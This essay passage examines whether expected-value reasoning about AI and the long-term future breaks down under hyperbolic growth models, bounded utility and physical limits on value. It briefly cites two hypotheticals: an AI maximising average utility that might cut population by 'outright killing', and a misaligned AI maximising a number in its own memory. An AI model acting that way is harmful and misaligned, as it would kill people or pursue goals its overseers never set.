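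This is the same threshold as for the total value up to t*, because averaging over evenly spread blow-up dates also means adding up the same curve at different distances from its end. If r is 2 or less, tomorrow's average is also infinite under any other distribution that allows t* to fall just after tomorrow.

Stronger acceleration gives a less extreme average, which may seem odd. The next table shows, for k = 0.02, how long A stays above two very high levels before it diverges.

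| r | Time above 1,000 | Time above 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2 years | 37 days |
| 2 | 18 days | 26 minutes |
| 3 | 13 minutes | less than a millisecond |

The second level is a thousand times as high as the first, so extreme values matter less and less only if the time spent at the second level is less than a thousandth of the time spent at the first. That fraction is about a thirtieth with r = 1.5, exactly a thousandth with r = 2, and a millionth with r = 3. With r = 3, the paths that still have a value in year 50 average just 2.2. But half the probability still belongs to paths with no value at all, so an exponent above 2 fixes only the infinite average.

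### On which side of 2 do the real exponents fall?

The curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population has an r of about 2.01, just inside the finite range. The estimates for world output come from *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the simulated histories. The paper also reports Kremer's earlier fits to population. It uses a parameter B, equal to r − 1, but the table gives all exponents in terms of r.

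| Quantity | Who fitted it | r | Average, where A has a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | von Foerster and colleagues | 2.01 | finite |
| World population | Kremer | 2.03 and 2.22 | finite |
| World population | Roodman | about 1.5 | infinite |
| World output | Roodman | 1.55 | infinite |
| World output per person | Roodman | 2.70 | finite |
| Output per person in France | Roodman | 1.95 | infinite |

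The result for world output is fairly secure, given the model. The estimated exponent is nine standard errors below 2, with a standard error of 0.05, and Roodman's other main fits to output range from 1.43 to 1.63. The exponent of 1.39 that Li and colleagues use for AI research is lower still. For population, the result depends on the estimation method, since Kremer and Roodman used similar data but got exponents on opposite sides of 2. The two fits to output per person are poor. In both, the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

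A tail exponent just above 2 is also little comfort, even though it keeps the average finite. Suppose a forecaster in 2021, five and a half years before von Foerster's date, takes the stated error of 5.5 years to mean that the blow-up is equally likely at any time in the next 11 years. The formula then gives a median population of 33 billion and an average of 1.7 trillion, about fifty times as large. If the power in the formula were 1 instead of 0.99, the average would be infinite. The stated error on that power is 0.009, so the data can't reliably distinguish the two cases, and a moral calculation that makes sense at 0.99 but collapses at 1 is of little use.

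The infinite average also arises in Roodman's stochastic model, which doesn't assume a smooth curve with an unknown end date. Instead, random shocks determine when each path explodes. An appendix gives formulas for when averages exist in that model. Applied to the output of paths that haven't yet exploded, they lead to the same threshold as before, with a finite average only if B is above 1, so r must be above 2. Roodman's preferred B is 0.55, which is below the threshold.

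The model also gives some probability of an explosion before any future date. For next year that probability is tiny but above zero, so the expected value of next year's world output is already infinite. The median, however, stays finite until 2047. Roodman plots the output projections as medians and percentiles, which are useful for describing the likely course of growth. But a median can't simply replace an expected value in a moral argument, because it doesn't depend on how good or bad the less likely outcomes are, and even a 40 percent risk of extinction may leave it unchanged.

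Older statistical methods can hide the problem. For example, Kremer's model explains growth from one observation to the next and adds a random error of limited size. Roodman objects that this doesn't capture how shocks compound from moment to moment, and that it may represent a heavy-tailed process as thin-tailed. So a finite average may result from the way the errors were modelled and be weak evidence about the growth process itself.

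### What this does to a choice

Suppose a casino offers two tickets for the St Petersburg game, both settled by the same coin flips. The second pays $100 more than the first however the coin lands, so it is better. But both have infinite expected value, because infinity plus 100 is still infinity. Expected value therefore ranks the tickets as equal, which is plainly wrong and so worse than giving no answer.

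The same happens with growth. Suppose one policy leaves the running example as it is, with t* somewhere between year 30 and year 70, and another also eradicates a disease, which adds 1 to the value of every possible outcome. In year 29 the expected values are 4.6 and 5.6, so the second policy has the higher value. In year 30 both are infinite and the policies tie, even though the second would still save the same people. Discounting year 30 heavily or giving the hyperbolic model only a small probability wouldn't break the tie, since any fixed fraction of infinity is still infinity.

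An infinite expectation can be compared with a finite one, although the infinite one is always greater, but an undefined expectation can't be. Suppose A measures how powerful AI systems are, and that power A brings a benefit of A if people control the systems and a harm of the same size if they don't. With a 90 percent chance of control in year 30, the expected benefit and the expected harm are both infinite, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Raising the chance of control to 99 percent ought to be a great improvement, but the expected value is still undefined. The Pasadena game, a variant of the St Petersburg game with alternating gains and losses, has a similar defect. Missing outcomes also make an expectation undefined, even when nothing is infinite.

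### The charge against longtermism

Vaden Masrani made a broader version of the objection in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, arguing that expected values over all possible futures are undefined. Strong longtermism is roughly the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. In Greaves and MacAskill's case for it, a philanthropist called Shivani compares the good she could do now with the good she could do for the far future. Masrani likened this to comparing three lives with "NaN" ("not a number"), which a computer returns when a calculation has no meaningful result.

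Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training, agreed that the expectation of the whole future is undefined but thought Masrani's argument proved both too little and too much. It proves too little because it depends on facts unrelated to Masrani's main complaints. If everyone were certain that the accessible universe was finite and that the future would end by some fixed date, the expectations would be defined, but Cotton-Barratt doubted that this should satisfy Masrani. Masrani's reply supports this doubt, because the underlying error he described, treating made-up numbers as comparable with real data, would still be an error in a finite universe.

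Cotton-Barratt objects that the argument would also rule out expected values where they work well. People use them to think about small risks, such as driving without a seat belt, and financial traders use them with subjective probabilities. Even a donation to prevent malaria has indirect effects on the distant future, and if those effects count, Shivani is comparing one undefined expected value with another.

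Ben, whom Masrani had thanked in the essay, answered that a finite timeline wouldn't help, because the set of possible futures would still be infinite and have too little structure for anyone to assign probabilities to it. He challenged Cotton-Barratt to write down the mathematical objects that such probabilities require: a set of possible outcomes, a collection of events, and a measure, which is a consistent rule for giving each event a probability.

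Another participant replied to Ben that the same reasoning would rule out forecasting how many guests will come to a Christmas party tomorrow. There are also infinitely many possible futures between now and the party, if only because a housemate could walk in and shout any whole number. Yet a host can estimate attendance by assigning probabilities only to the number of guests and ignoring almost everything else about those futures. A longtermist can do the same with the number of people alive in a trillion years, or the year in which some technology arrives.

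The reply to Ben also distinguished two things that the worry about measures could mean. One is that no measure exists. This is implausible for Masrani's example of people shouting whole numbers, because a probability for each number fixes the probability of every set of numbers. In standard mathematics, some sets of real numbers have no measurable length, but they are too strange for anyone to draw, and changing the axioms avoids them altogether. It would be absurd to let uncertainty about the axiom of choice stop us from deciding whether to help people who will live a million years from now.

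The other possible meaning is that many measures exist and nothing singles one out, and Masrani confirmed that this was the intended one. For instance, given infinitely many black balls and infinitely many white ones, one can lay out the same balls alternately or with two black for every white, so counting them doesn't fix the proportion that are black. But probabilities seldom come from counting. A radioactive atom could decay at any of infinitely many moments, and physicists know which distribution to use because they have evidence about how atoms decay.

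That answer is convincing for atoms and party guests but less so for blow-up dates. Nobody has observed many civilisations approaching a singularity, and the range from year 30 to year 70 was an assumption. The participant who raised the party example accepted that finding suitable probabilities for the distant future might be too hard. But the difficulty would come from a lack of evidence, and it would be just as serious if there were only ten possible futures.

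None of this answers the separate worry about divergence. The example with an uncertain t* fully meets Ben's challenge. The possible outcomes are the dates from year 30 to year 70, the events are intervals of dates and the sets that can be built from them in the usual ways, and the probability of an interval is its length divided by 40. Every probability is well defined, and the expected value of A in year 30 is still infinite. The party example doesn't help either, because the number of guests has a finite average only because a house holds a limited number of people. The number of people alive in a trillion years is also a whole number, but that doesn't guarantee a finite average, since the prizes in the St Petersburg game are whole numbers too and their average is infinite.

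Cotton-Barratt's two criticisms also apply to divergence, though with less force. First, the infinite average would disappear if A had a known maximum, so it is not an objection to caring about the far future as such. Second, if it were a reason to give up expected values, it would apply everywhere, since Roodman's model makes even next year's expected output infinite and governments still have to set budgets. But the success of expected values in decisions about seat belts is evidence only about decisions whose possible outcomes are limited in size, so it gives no reason to trust a calculation in which the average is infinite.

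It is mathematically possible to assign probabilities to the future, so the objection that nobody can do so fails. But a narrower objection holds, because anyone who gives some probability to a hyperbolic curve, takes value as proportional to A and follows the curve to its possible blow-up dates gets expected values that can't rank the options. Cotton-Barratt accepts something close to this and advises against making decisions by literally taking the expected number of future lives. Cotton-Barratt also thinks that the long-term effects of our actions would still matter more than the short-term ones if we put an artificial cap on the size of the future. That may well be right, but the growth equation contains no such cap, and anyone who adds one has to justify its size.

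## Does a bounded utility function solve the problem?

A bounded utility function limits how much the size of the future matters, rather than the size itself. If utility has a maximum, an infinite outcome has a finite value, and so does any gamble that includes one. This works well when the infinite quantity is consumption per person, but it fails when the number of people or the length of the future grows without limit. A cap on the value of those is much harder to defend.

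### Utility with a maximum

Economists often use this formula for the utility of one person in one year:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, in units that make today's average 1, and ū is a constant. γ (gamma), which economists call the coefficient of relative risk aversion, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1 the formula divides by zero, so economists use u(c) = ū + log c instead. Relative risk aversion is constant in this formula, so someone with this utility is equally willing to gamble 10 percent of their consumption whether they are rich or poor.

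Doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a half if γ = 1, a quarter if γ = 2 and an eighth if γ = 3. If γ is above 1, the term c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) is negative and shrinks towards zero as c grows, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. With γ = 2, for example, doubling today's consumption adds 1/2 to utility, the next doubling adds 1/4 and the next 1/8, so even infinitely many doublings add only 1. Utility has no upper limit if γ is 1 or below, because each doubling adds about 0.69 when γ = 1 and more than the one before when γ is below 1.

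The constant ū also sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, since death counts as zero. Jones chooses it to match what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying. They value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. To match that, ū must be 6 with log utility, 7 with γ = 2 and 6.5 with γ = 3.

| Consumption | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
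|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 times today's | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 100 times | 10.6 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

If γ = 2, a year of infinite consumption is only a sixth better than a year at the present American average. This changes Jones's calculation for an AI that brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. The best policy is to run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. With γ = 2 that takes four and a half years, instead of 40 with log utility, and consumption rises by 57 percent at a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the AI isn't worth starting under any of these utility functions, because the growth rate is then only five times the risk and a year of life is already worth six times a year's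 consumption.

Jones assumes that growth stops when the AI does. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on an effective altruism forum, lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year without AI. The optimal time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15 with γ just above 1, and to zero with γ = 2 or 3. The post also considers a six-month pause that makes the AI 5 or 10 percent safer. In most of its cases, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain in safety. The exceptions all have a low γ.

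### A finite answer for infinite consumption

In Jones's second model, which includes a singularity, adopting the AI either kills everyone immediately, with probability δ, or makes consumption infinite immediately and forever. Without the AI, consumption grows at an ordinary rate g₀ of 2 percent a year. The cutoff δ* is the largest one-time extinction risk at which adopting the AI is no worse than not adopting it.

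To find it, Jones adds up everyone's utility over all future years. Later years count for less, at a discount rate ρ, but births at rate b and deaths at rate m change the number of people who benefit. Together these make the weight on future years shrink at the rate d = ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent and m at 1 percent, so d is 2 percent. Per person alive today, the total value is then

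- with the singularity: ū/d
- without AI: ū/d − 1/[(γ − 1)(d + (γ − 1)g₀)]

The part after the minus sign is the shortfall, the utility that people miss because their consumption is finite. At the cutoff, a chance 1 − δ* of the singularity is worth exactly as much as life without AI. So δ* is the shortfall divided by ū/d, which simplifies to

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/d)

where v = 6 is the value of a year of life today, in years of consumption. For γ = 2 the totals are 350 with the singularity and 325 without it. The cutoff is therefore 25/350, or 1/7 × 1/2, which is 7.1 percent. For γ = 3 it is 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6 percent. The first fraction in each product is how far utility is below its maximum today. The other fraction reduces it because ordinary growth would close much of the gap anyway.

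The next table gives the cutoffs for a singularity and for steady growth of 10 percent a year. In the last column, the AI also halves mortality, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | – | 100% | 100% |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2 or 3, replacing 10 percent growth with an instant singularity moves the cutoff by only two or three percentage points at most. This answers the objection for this calculation, because someone who rejects the infinity in the model can still use its result.

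The row for γ = 1.01 shows that having a maximum isn't enough to make the infinity harmless. Utility also has to get close to that maximum at levels of consumption that people might reach. Here the maximum is 106, and consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 10^30 for utility to get halfway there from today's 6. An immediate million-fold rise in consumption would justify a risk of 63 percent, so the rest of the 93 percent depends on still higher levels.

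### The infinity returns through the length of the future

Halving mortality raises the cutoff far more than infinite consumption does. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both affect how many years people live. Extra years don't pass through the utility function, so their value doesn't level off. With γ = 2, the total with the singularity rises from 350 to 7/0.015, or about 467, while the total without AI remains 325.

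Giving more weight to the future can therefore raise or lower the cutoff. If the AI doesn't reduce mortality, the cutoff falls, because losing the future counts for more and ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the maximum anyway. When Jones lowers ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the cutoff for γ = 2 drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it reaches zero as d does. But if the AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent.

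This happens because the total is close to diverging. The value of the future is roughly ū/d, and at ρ − b = −0.45 percent, d is 0.55 percent without AI but only 0.05 percent with it. At −0.5 percent, d with AI is zero, so the total with AI is infinite and any risk short of certain extinction becomes acceptable. At −1 percent, both totals are infinite and can't be compared. Utility never exceeds 7 for anyone in any year, but the total over infinitely many years can still be infinite.

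Jones's formula holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. To show that the result doesn't depend on this, Jones describes a world with a constant number of births each year and no discounting, where doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population. A planner who adds up utility and compares the two populations once each has stabilized would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. That is still an enormous gamble, but far below the limit of 100 percent, so permanent population growth does account for the infinity.

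### An uncertain blow-up date

Jones's singularity happens immediately, whereas heavy tails come from not knowing when a singularity will happen. Suppose A in the running example is consumption per person, and t* is again equally likely to fall at any time between year 30 and year 70. Suppose also that consumption stays infinite after the blow-up, which the equation does not determine.

| Year | Average of A | Average utility, γ = 1 | Average utility, γ = 2 |
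|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 6.03 | 6.00 |
| 29 | 4.6 | 7.11 | 6.58 |
| 30 | infinite | 7.22 | 6.60 |
| 31 | infinite | infinite | 6.62 |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | 6.90 |
| 70 | infinite | infinite | 7.00 |

The average of A becomes infinite in year 30 because the probability only halves each time A doubles. Log utility rises by 0.69 with each doubling, so its average is still finite.

The average of log A is also finite for every r above 1, because the chance that A exceeds a high level a falls as a^(−(r − 1)), so the chance that log A exceeds y falls as e^(−(r − 1)y). For γ between 0 and 1, average utility over paths that haven't blown up is finite only if r is above 2 − γ. With Roodman's exponent of 1.55 for world output, any γ above 0.45 keeps it finite.

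By year 31, one path in forty has passed its own t*. Consumption on those paths is infinite, so average log utility is infinite too. Log utility therefore removes the heavy tail before t* but not the infinite outcome after it. With γ = 2, average utility is finite in every year.

Log utility doesn't remove every heavy tail. In the equation dA/dt = 0.02A(log A)², log A grows exactly as A does in the running example, so an uncertain t* makes the average of log A infinite in year 30. More generally, for any utility function without a maximum, one can design a St Petersburg game with infinite expected utility. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas trace this point to Karl Menger in 1934.

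A maximum also limits how much the missing outcomes after t* can add to expected utility, but it doesn't supply those outcomes. In year 50, half the paths have blown up. If they all lead to infinite consumption, expected utility with γ = 2 is 6.9, and if they all lead to extinction, it is 3.4. The growth equation can't narrow that range. Expected utility could be even lower if the paths lead to poverty, because the same utility function falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Climate economists ran into this problem too.

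### Is there evidence that γ is above 1?

Jones prefers a γ above 1 partly because of the unappealing cutoff of 100 percent, and notes that many economists also use such values. If the cutoff were the only reason for this choice, assuming bounded utility would avoid the objection without answering it.

There is independent evidence, however. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that most estimates are above 1, and they take 1.5 as realistic. They consider values from 0.7 to 2, a range they think comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, also puts the measured value at about 1.5.

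These estimates come from people's choices about things like saving and work, at levels of consumption that people have had. Whether utility has a maximum depends on what happens beyond those levels. Inferring a maximum from the estimates means assuming that a power law in utility holds indefinitely, just as predicting a singularity means assuming that a power law in growth does.

For example, suppose that utility follows the curve for γ = 2 up to 100 times today's consumption and then rises logarithmically, with the same slope where the two curves meet. No existing data could distinguish this function from the original, but it has no maximum, so the cutoff for a singularity rises from 7.1 to 100 percent. If consumption instead rises immediately by a factor of a billion and stays there, the new function gives a cutoff of 9.1 percent and the original still gives 7.1. The two functions are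 nearly equal at any plausible level of consumption. So the evidence supports a cutoff of several percent for very large finite gains, but it can't support any cutoff for an infinite gain.

It is also unclear whether γ measures the right thing. In this formula, γ represents both people's attitude to risk and their willingness to move consumption from one year to another, and Jones also uses it to decide how much extinction risk humanity should take. Growiec and Prettner warn that these attitudes may not be linked. They add that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who may be unusually fond of risk, will probably make the decision, and they suggest a γ of 1 or less to represent that case. That value may help predict what such people will do, but it isn't a reason to think the gamble is a good one.

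### The same maximum with very different answers

Growiec and Prettner's model has no literal singularity, which they consider physically impossible. In their main example, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and the future is discounted at 3 percent a year. With γ = 1.5, an immediate extinction risk of 0.28 percent would be enough to make the AI not worth having.

Jones's formulas give 16 percent for the same growth rates, discount rate and γ. The difference comes from how close people already are to maximum utility. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the lowest consumption that keeps a person alive, and their published cutoffs imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level, so somebody who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, utility is then already 99.5 percent of its maximum, and faster growth can raise it very little.

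| γ | Cutoff in Growiec and Prettner | Cutoff with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

The right-hand column is more believable. Growiec and Prettner's numbers imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption if γ = 1.5, and about 47,000 if γ = 2, whereas the American data suggest about six. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum for survival, their method would give a cutoff of 8.8 percent for γ = 1.5. A maximum guarantees a finite answer, but that answer can still be wrong by a factor of fifty or more, and the two calculations look equally precise.

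Growiec and Prettner's results for γ = 0.7 show that a moral calculation can break down without any singularity. At that value, growth of 30 percent a year raises utility faster than a 3 percent discount rate reduces it, so the total is infinite and any risk short of certainty is acceptable. With a discount rate of 0.2 percent, even ordinary growth makes the total infinite, and they mark the comparison as "not defined".

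Log utility gives finite totals in their model but implies a strange combination of attitudes. The planner would accept a 45 percent risk of extinction to get the AI. Once the AI existed, the same planner would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of extinction. That sacrifice lowers log utility by only about 2 units, and people whose consumption grows by 30 percent a year soon have far more utility than that.

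### When the number of people grows without limit

So far, consumption per person has been the quantity that becomes infinite, but von Foerster's curve described population, and many moral arguments about the future depend on how many people there will be. If each person's utility is at most 7, the total for ten billion people is at most 70 billion, but the total for infinitely many people has no limit. Suppose A in the running example is the number of people, and each person always has today's consumption. Total utility is then 6A, and if t* is uncertain, average total utility in year 30 is infinite whatever γ is.

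Pregnancy keeps human populations from growing like that, but software can be copied much faster. harsimony notes that AI could raise population growth, especially if digital minds count morally. harsimony's post replaces b − m in Jones's formula with a population growth rate n, which AI can change. With a singularity in consumption, the total value of the future is then proportional to ū/(ρ − n). As n rises towards ρ, this value goes to infinity and the cutoff goes to 100 percent.

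For still higher n, harsimony's cutoff exceeds 100 percent, which harsimony rightly finds baffling. The expression ū/(ρ − n) is valid only while n is below ρ, and above that the sum diverges. The impossible risks therefore come from using a formula outside its valid range, as does the population of −50 that the running example would give for year 51.

The forum post that extended Jones's first model finds a related effect. If running the AI makes the population grow at a rate of n a year, that growth offsets n of the annual extinction risk. If n is at least as large as the risk, running the AI for another year is always worthwhile. Steady exponential growth is enough for both results, without a population explosion.

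harsimony proposes applying a utility function to the number of people as well. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable extinction risk is 52 percent when value is proportional to population, 36 percent when it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent when it has a maximum. The logarithm would still fail if the population became infinite. The version with a maximum would survive even that, because nobody's utility can exceed one limit and the number of people can't add more than another.

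Another way to avoid a diverging sum is to use an average instead. If value is the average utility of the people alive at a given time, it can never exceed 7, however many people there are. But extra lives, however happy, then add nothing unless they raise the average. Growiec and Prettner note that an AI maximising average utility would aim for a small population, and might pursue this through measures ranging from birth control to "outright killing".

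### Is it too timid to put a limit on value?

Beckstead and Thomas examine what limits on value imply, starting with a story about a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years and has a 99.9 percent chance of working. The man accepts, and the devil offers a hundred years at 99.9 percent of that probability, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

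Each swap looked like a good one, but together they exchange a certain good for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three properties, and they find all three unpalatable:

- A timid theory allows people to refuse an arbitrarily large gain because it would slightly lower the chance of getting anything.
- A reckless theory favours giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of something sufficiently large.
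- A non-transitive theory can rank one option above another and that one above a third, without ranking the first above the third.

A theory that ranks gambles by expected value is timid if it sets a maximum on value and reckless if it doesn't, so bounded utility is a timid theory.

Timidity about consumption seems reasonable. With γ = 2, somebody with 1,000 times today's consumption would refuse to swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of 10,000 times today's consumption and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Most people would surely refuse too, since it is hard to imagine what the extra consumption would be for.

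Bounded value is much less plausible for lives. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people, and we change it so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 people in 99 percent of cases and 999 in the rest. This is clearly an improvement. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller one by one, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If the value of saving lives is bounded, the original raffle can be better than this one, and then at least one of the changes must have made things worse.

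A limit on total value also makes the importance of helping people depend on how many others have existed, even those who have nothing to do with them. If enough good lives have already existed in remote galaxies, the total is close to its maximum, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty adds almost nothing. Jones avoids this problem by applying the maximum to each person separately, so nobody's life matters less because other people exist. A limit per person is fairly easy to defend, but it leaves the total without a maximum, so an infinite population can still have infinite value.

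Timidity doesn't rule out long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite exclude the possibility that earlier generations suffered terribly and hid the evidence. If the official history is true, the world's value is already near its maximum, and making everyone alive better off adds almost nothing. It may then be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the hidden suffering really happened.

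These problems are not decisive, because recklessness is at least as awkward. A reckless person prefers a suitable St Petersburg game to every prize it could yield, and so would swap any winnings for another go. They also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas describe a future society that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible but keeps spending nearly everything on looking for it, when it could have built a utopia. Jones's cutoff of 100 percent is the same preference applied to a singularity. Some people separate the value of an outcome from the weight it gets in a risky choice and cap only the weight, but the resulting choices are just as timid.

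Nobody can be sure which of these views is right, and Beckstead and Thomas show that this uncertainty favours recklessness. Suppose somebody thinks that value probably has a maximum but gives some credence to a theory on which it has none. If they treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximise expected utility, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies, under mild conditions, that their utility must be a weighted sum of the utilities in the two theories. The sum has no maximum if one of its terms has none. In Jones's model, a planner who gives log utility a weight of 1 percent and γ = 2 a weight of 99 percent gets infinite utility from a singularity, so their cutoff is 100 percent.

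One could avoid this by following whichever theory seems most likely and ignoring the rest, as the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have proposed. The planner's cutoff would then stay at 7.1 percent even if the planner gave log utility a 49 percent chance of being right, but it would jump to 100 percent if that chance rose to 51 percent.

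## Does a physical limit on growth solve the problem?

A maximum on each person's utility doesn't help when the number of people grows without limit. A physical limit might, because it limits the number of people. If the part of the universe we can reach holds only so much matter and energy, then population, output and computing power all have a ceiling, M, and total utility is finite even if every life counts equally. This removes the infinity, but many of the resulting expected values depend almost entirely on M, which nobody knows to within a factor of a million.

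### The limit from the speed of light

*What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) starts with ordinary economic growth. At 2 percent a year, world output would multiply by 10^860 in 100,000 years. Nothing sent from Earth could get far beyond the Milky Way in that time, and the galaxy and its surroundings have a mass of about 3 × 10^42 kilograms. To see how much value that mass could yield, the paper makes a series of deliberately absurd assumptions and calculates the steady return each would represent on the present value of today's economy.

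| What the galaxy's mass becomes | Annual return over 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, at about $5,000 a gram | 0.075% |
| People who each produce $1 million a year | 0.08% |
| People who each produce today's world output every year | 0.1% |
| People who each produce 10^100 dollars a year | 0.3% |

The return stays well below 2 percent even in the last three rows, where the galaxy becomes 4 × 10^40 people at once, with no matter set aside for air or food.

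Over longer periods, the matter within reach grows at most as fast as the volume of a sphere whose edge moves outward at the speed of light, which is proportional to the cube of time. After t years, that volume is growing at a rate of 3/t a year, or 0.3 percent in year 1,000 and 0.003 percent in year 100,000. Growth at any constant percentage rate eventually exceeds this limit. The limit is even stricter because the universe's expansion is accelerating. Distant galaxies recede too fast for anyone to catch them, and *Universal Limits on Computation* concludes that only a finite volume is accessible even after an infinite time.

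Ord (2024), in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, points out that if the affectable universe has only finitely many possible states, even linear growth cannot continue forever, because it would eventually exceed any bound. Physical limits therefore contradict every model of endless growth, including the exponential models that economists routinely use, and not just models with a singularity.

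### The limit from information

A limit on matter doesn't by itself limit value, because an economy can grow richer by arranging the same atoms in better ways. A novel, for example, is worth more than the same paper left blank.

Sandberg and Manheim therefore turn to the number of possible arrangements. Physicists believe that a cubic centimetre can store at most about 10^66 bits, because packing in more would take so much energy that a black hole would form. The Milky Way has a volume of about 10^68 cubic centimetres, which gives 10^134 bits. A stricter bound that also accounts for the available energy gives 2.5 × 10^106 bits for the galaxy and 8.3 × 10^121 for the reachable universe. Each bound leaves a finite number of possible states, so if every state has a finite value, one of them must have the highest.

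Someone could still insist that one thing is infinitely better than another. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite values can produce the same choices between outcomes that are certain. Suppose a person would never give up a banana for any number of blueberries. The galaxy has enough mass for about 3 × 10^45 blueberries, so if a blueberry is worth 1 and a banana slightly more than 3 × 10^45, no possible pile of blueberries outweighs a banana. If a human life also outranks any number of bananas, it needs a value of about 6 × 10^88.

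The method shows that value can be finite, but not how large it is. A number more than 10^133 digits long could be stored in 10^134 bits, and a value system that treated the stored number as the value would have a maximum that large. Sandberg and Manheim think nobody has such a value system, except perhaps a misaligned AI that maximises the number in its own memory. But physics permits it, so they have to appeal to what people care about to rule it out.

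### If current physics is wrong

All of this assumes that current physics is roughly right. For settlement to continue without end, several independent findings would have to be wrong. One is the measured ratio of pressure to density for dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion. The ratio would have to be above −1/3, but the measurement Sandberg and Manheim cite is −0.98 ± 0.06. Matter would also have to last for ever, but many theories predict that protons eventually decay.

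Sandberg and Manheim give two reasons for thinking that future discoveries won't remove the limits. New theories usually extend old ones rather than overturn them, and they have tended to add restrictions. Relativity, for example, added a maximum speed that Newton's mechanics didn't have. These are good reasons to consider infinite opportunities improbable, but they don't make the probability zero. A reader in a forum discussion of *the upper limit of value* objected that any nonzero credence in physics that allows infinities makes the expected value infinite again. Sandberg and Manheim concede this in their conclusion.

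One response is to question whether expected value is the right guide here. People often defend it by pointing to repeated bets. A 60 percent chance of $200 may look worse than a certain $100, but someone who faces many such choices will almost surely do better by gambling each time. This defence doesn't apply to uncertainty about the laws of physics, because nobody can repeat or hedge that bet.

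That is true, but the objection also applies when no infinities are involved. Humanity's survival of the arrival of powerful AI is also a one-off gamble, so if expected value is unreliable for such gambles, it is unreliable for most of the moral arguments at stake. Tarsney and Wilkinson are more cautious in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. They argue that if we can affect only a finite part of the universe, many theories let us reason as if only that part existed, but that improbable scenarios in which our actions have infinite effects remain an unsolved problem.

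### How high is the ceiling for AI?

For AI policy, the limits of the galaxy are less relevant than the limits AI would meet first. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates these in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it.

The software estimate starts from the human brain, which performs about 10^24 operations while a person grows up and learns. Forethought projected that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations. If each operation is equally useful, software could improve 100,000-fold before it learned as efficiently as a person. It could then become more efficient than the brain, since people spend little of their childhood studying and evolution had to work with biological materials. To account for this, Forethought multiplies the estimate by a further 10^4 to 10^10,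 a range taken from work by Davidson and Houlden. The combined improvement is between 10^9 and 10^15, with a geometric midpoint of 10^12.

For chips, Forethought uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Current chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule and the limit allows about 3 × 10^19, although reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could exceed that. The number of chips depends on how much energy people can capture to run them.

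| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | 10^6 |
| Chip production, with solar power on Earth | 10^5 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | 10^14 |
| All three, with solar power on Earth | 10^23 |
| All three, with all the Sun's energy | 10^32 |

The software figure has the weakest support. In an online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one author said the range beyond the brain came from asking various people to guess the size of the gains and having others review the answers. The same author called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be fair.

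Progress could also stop well short of these figures, for several reasons that Ord lists. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information that nobody has written down. An explosion could also stall because of some limitation in the AI that started it.

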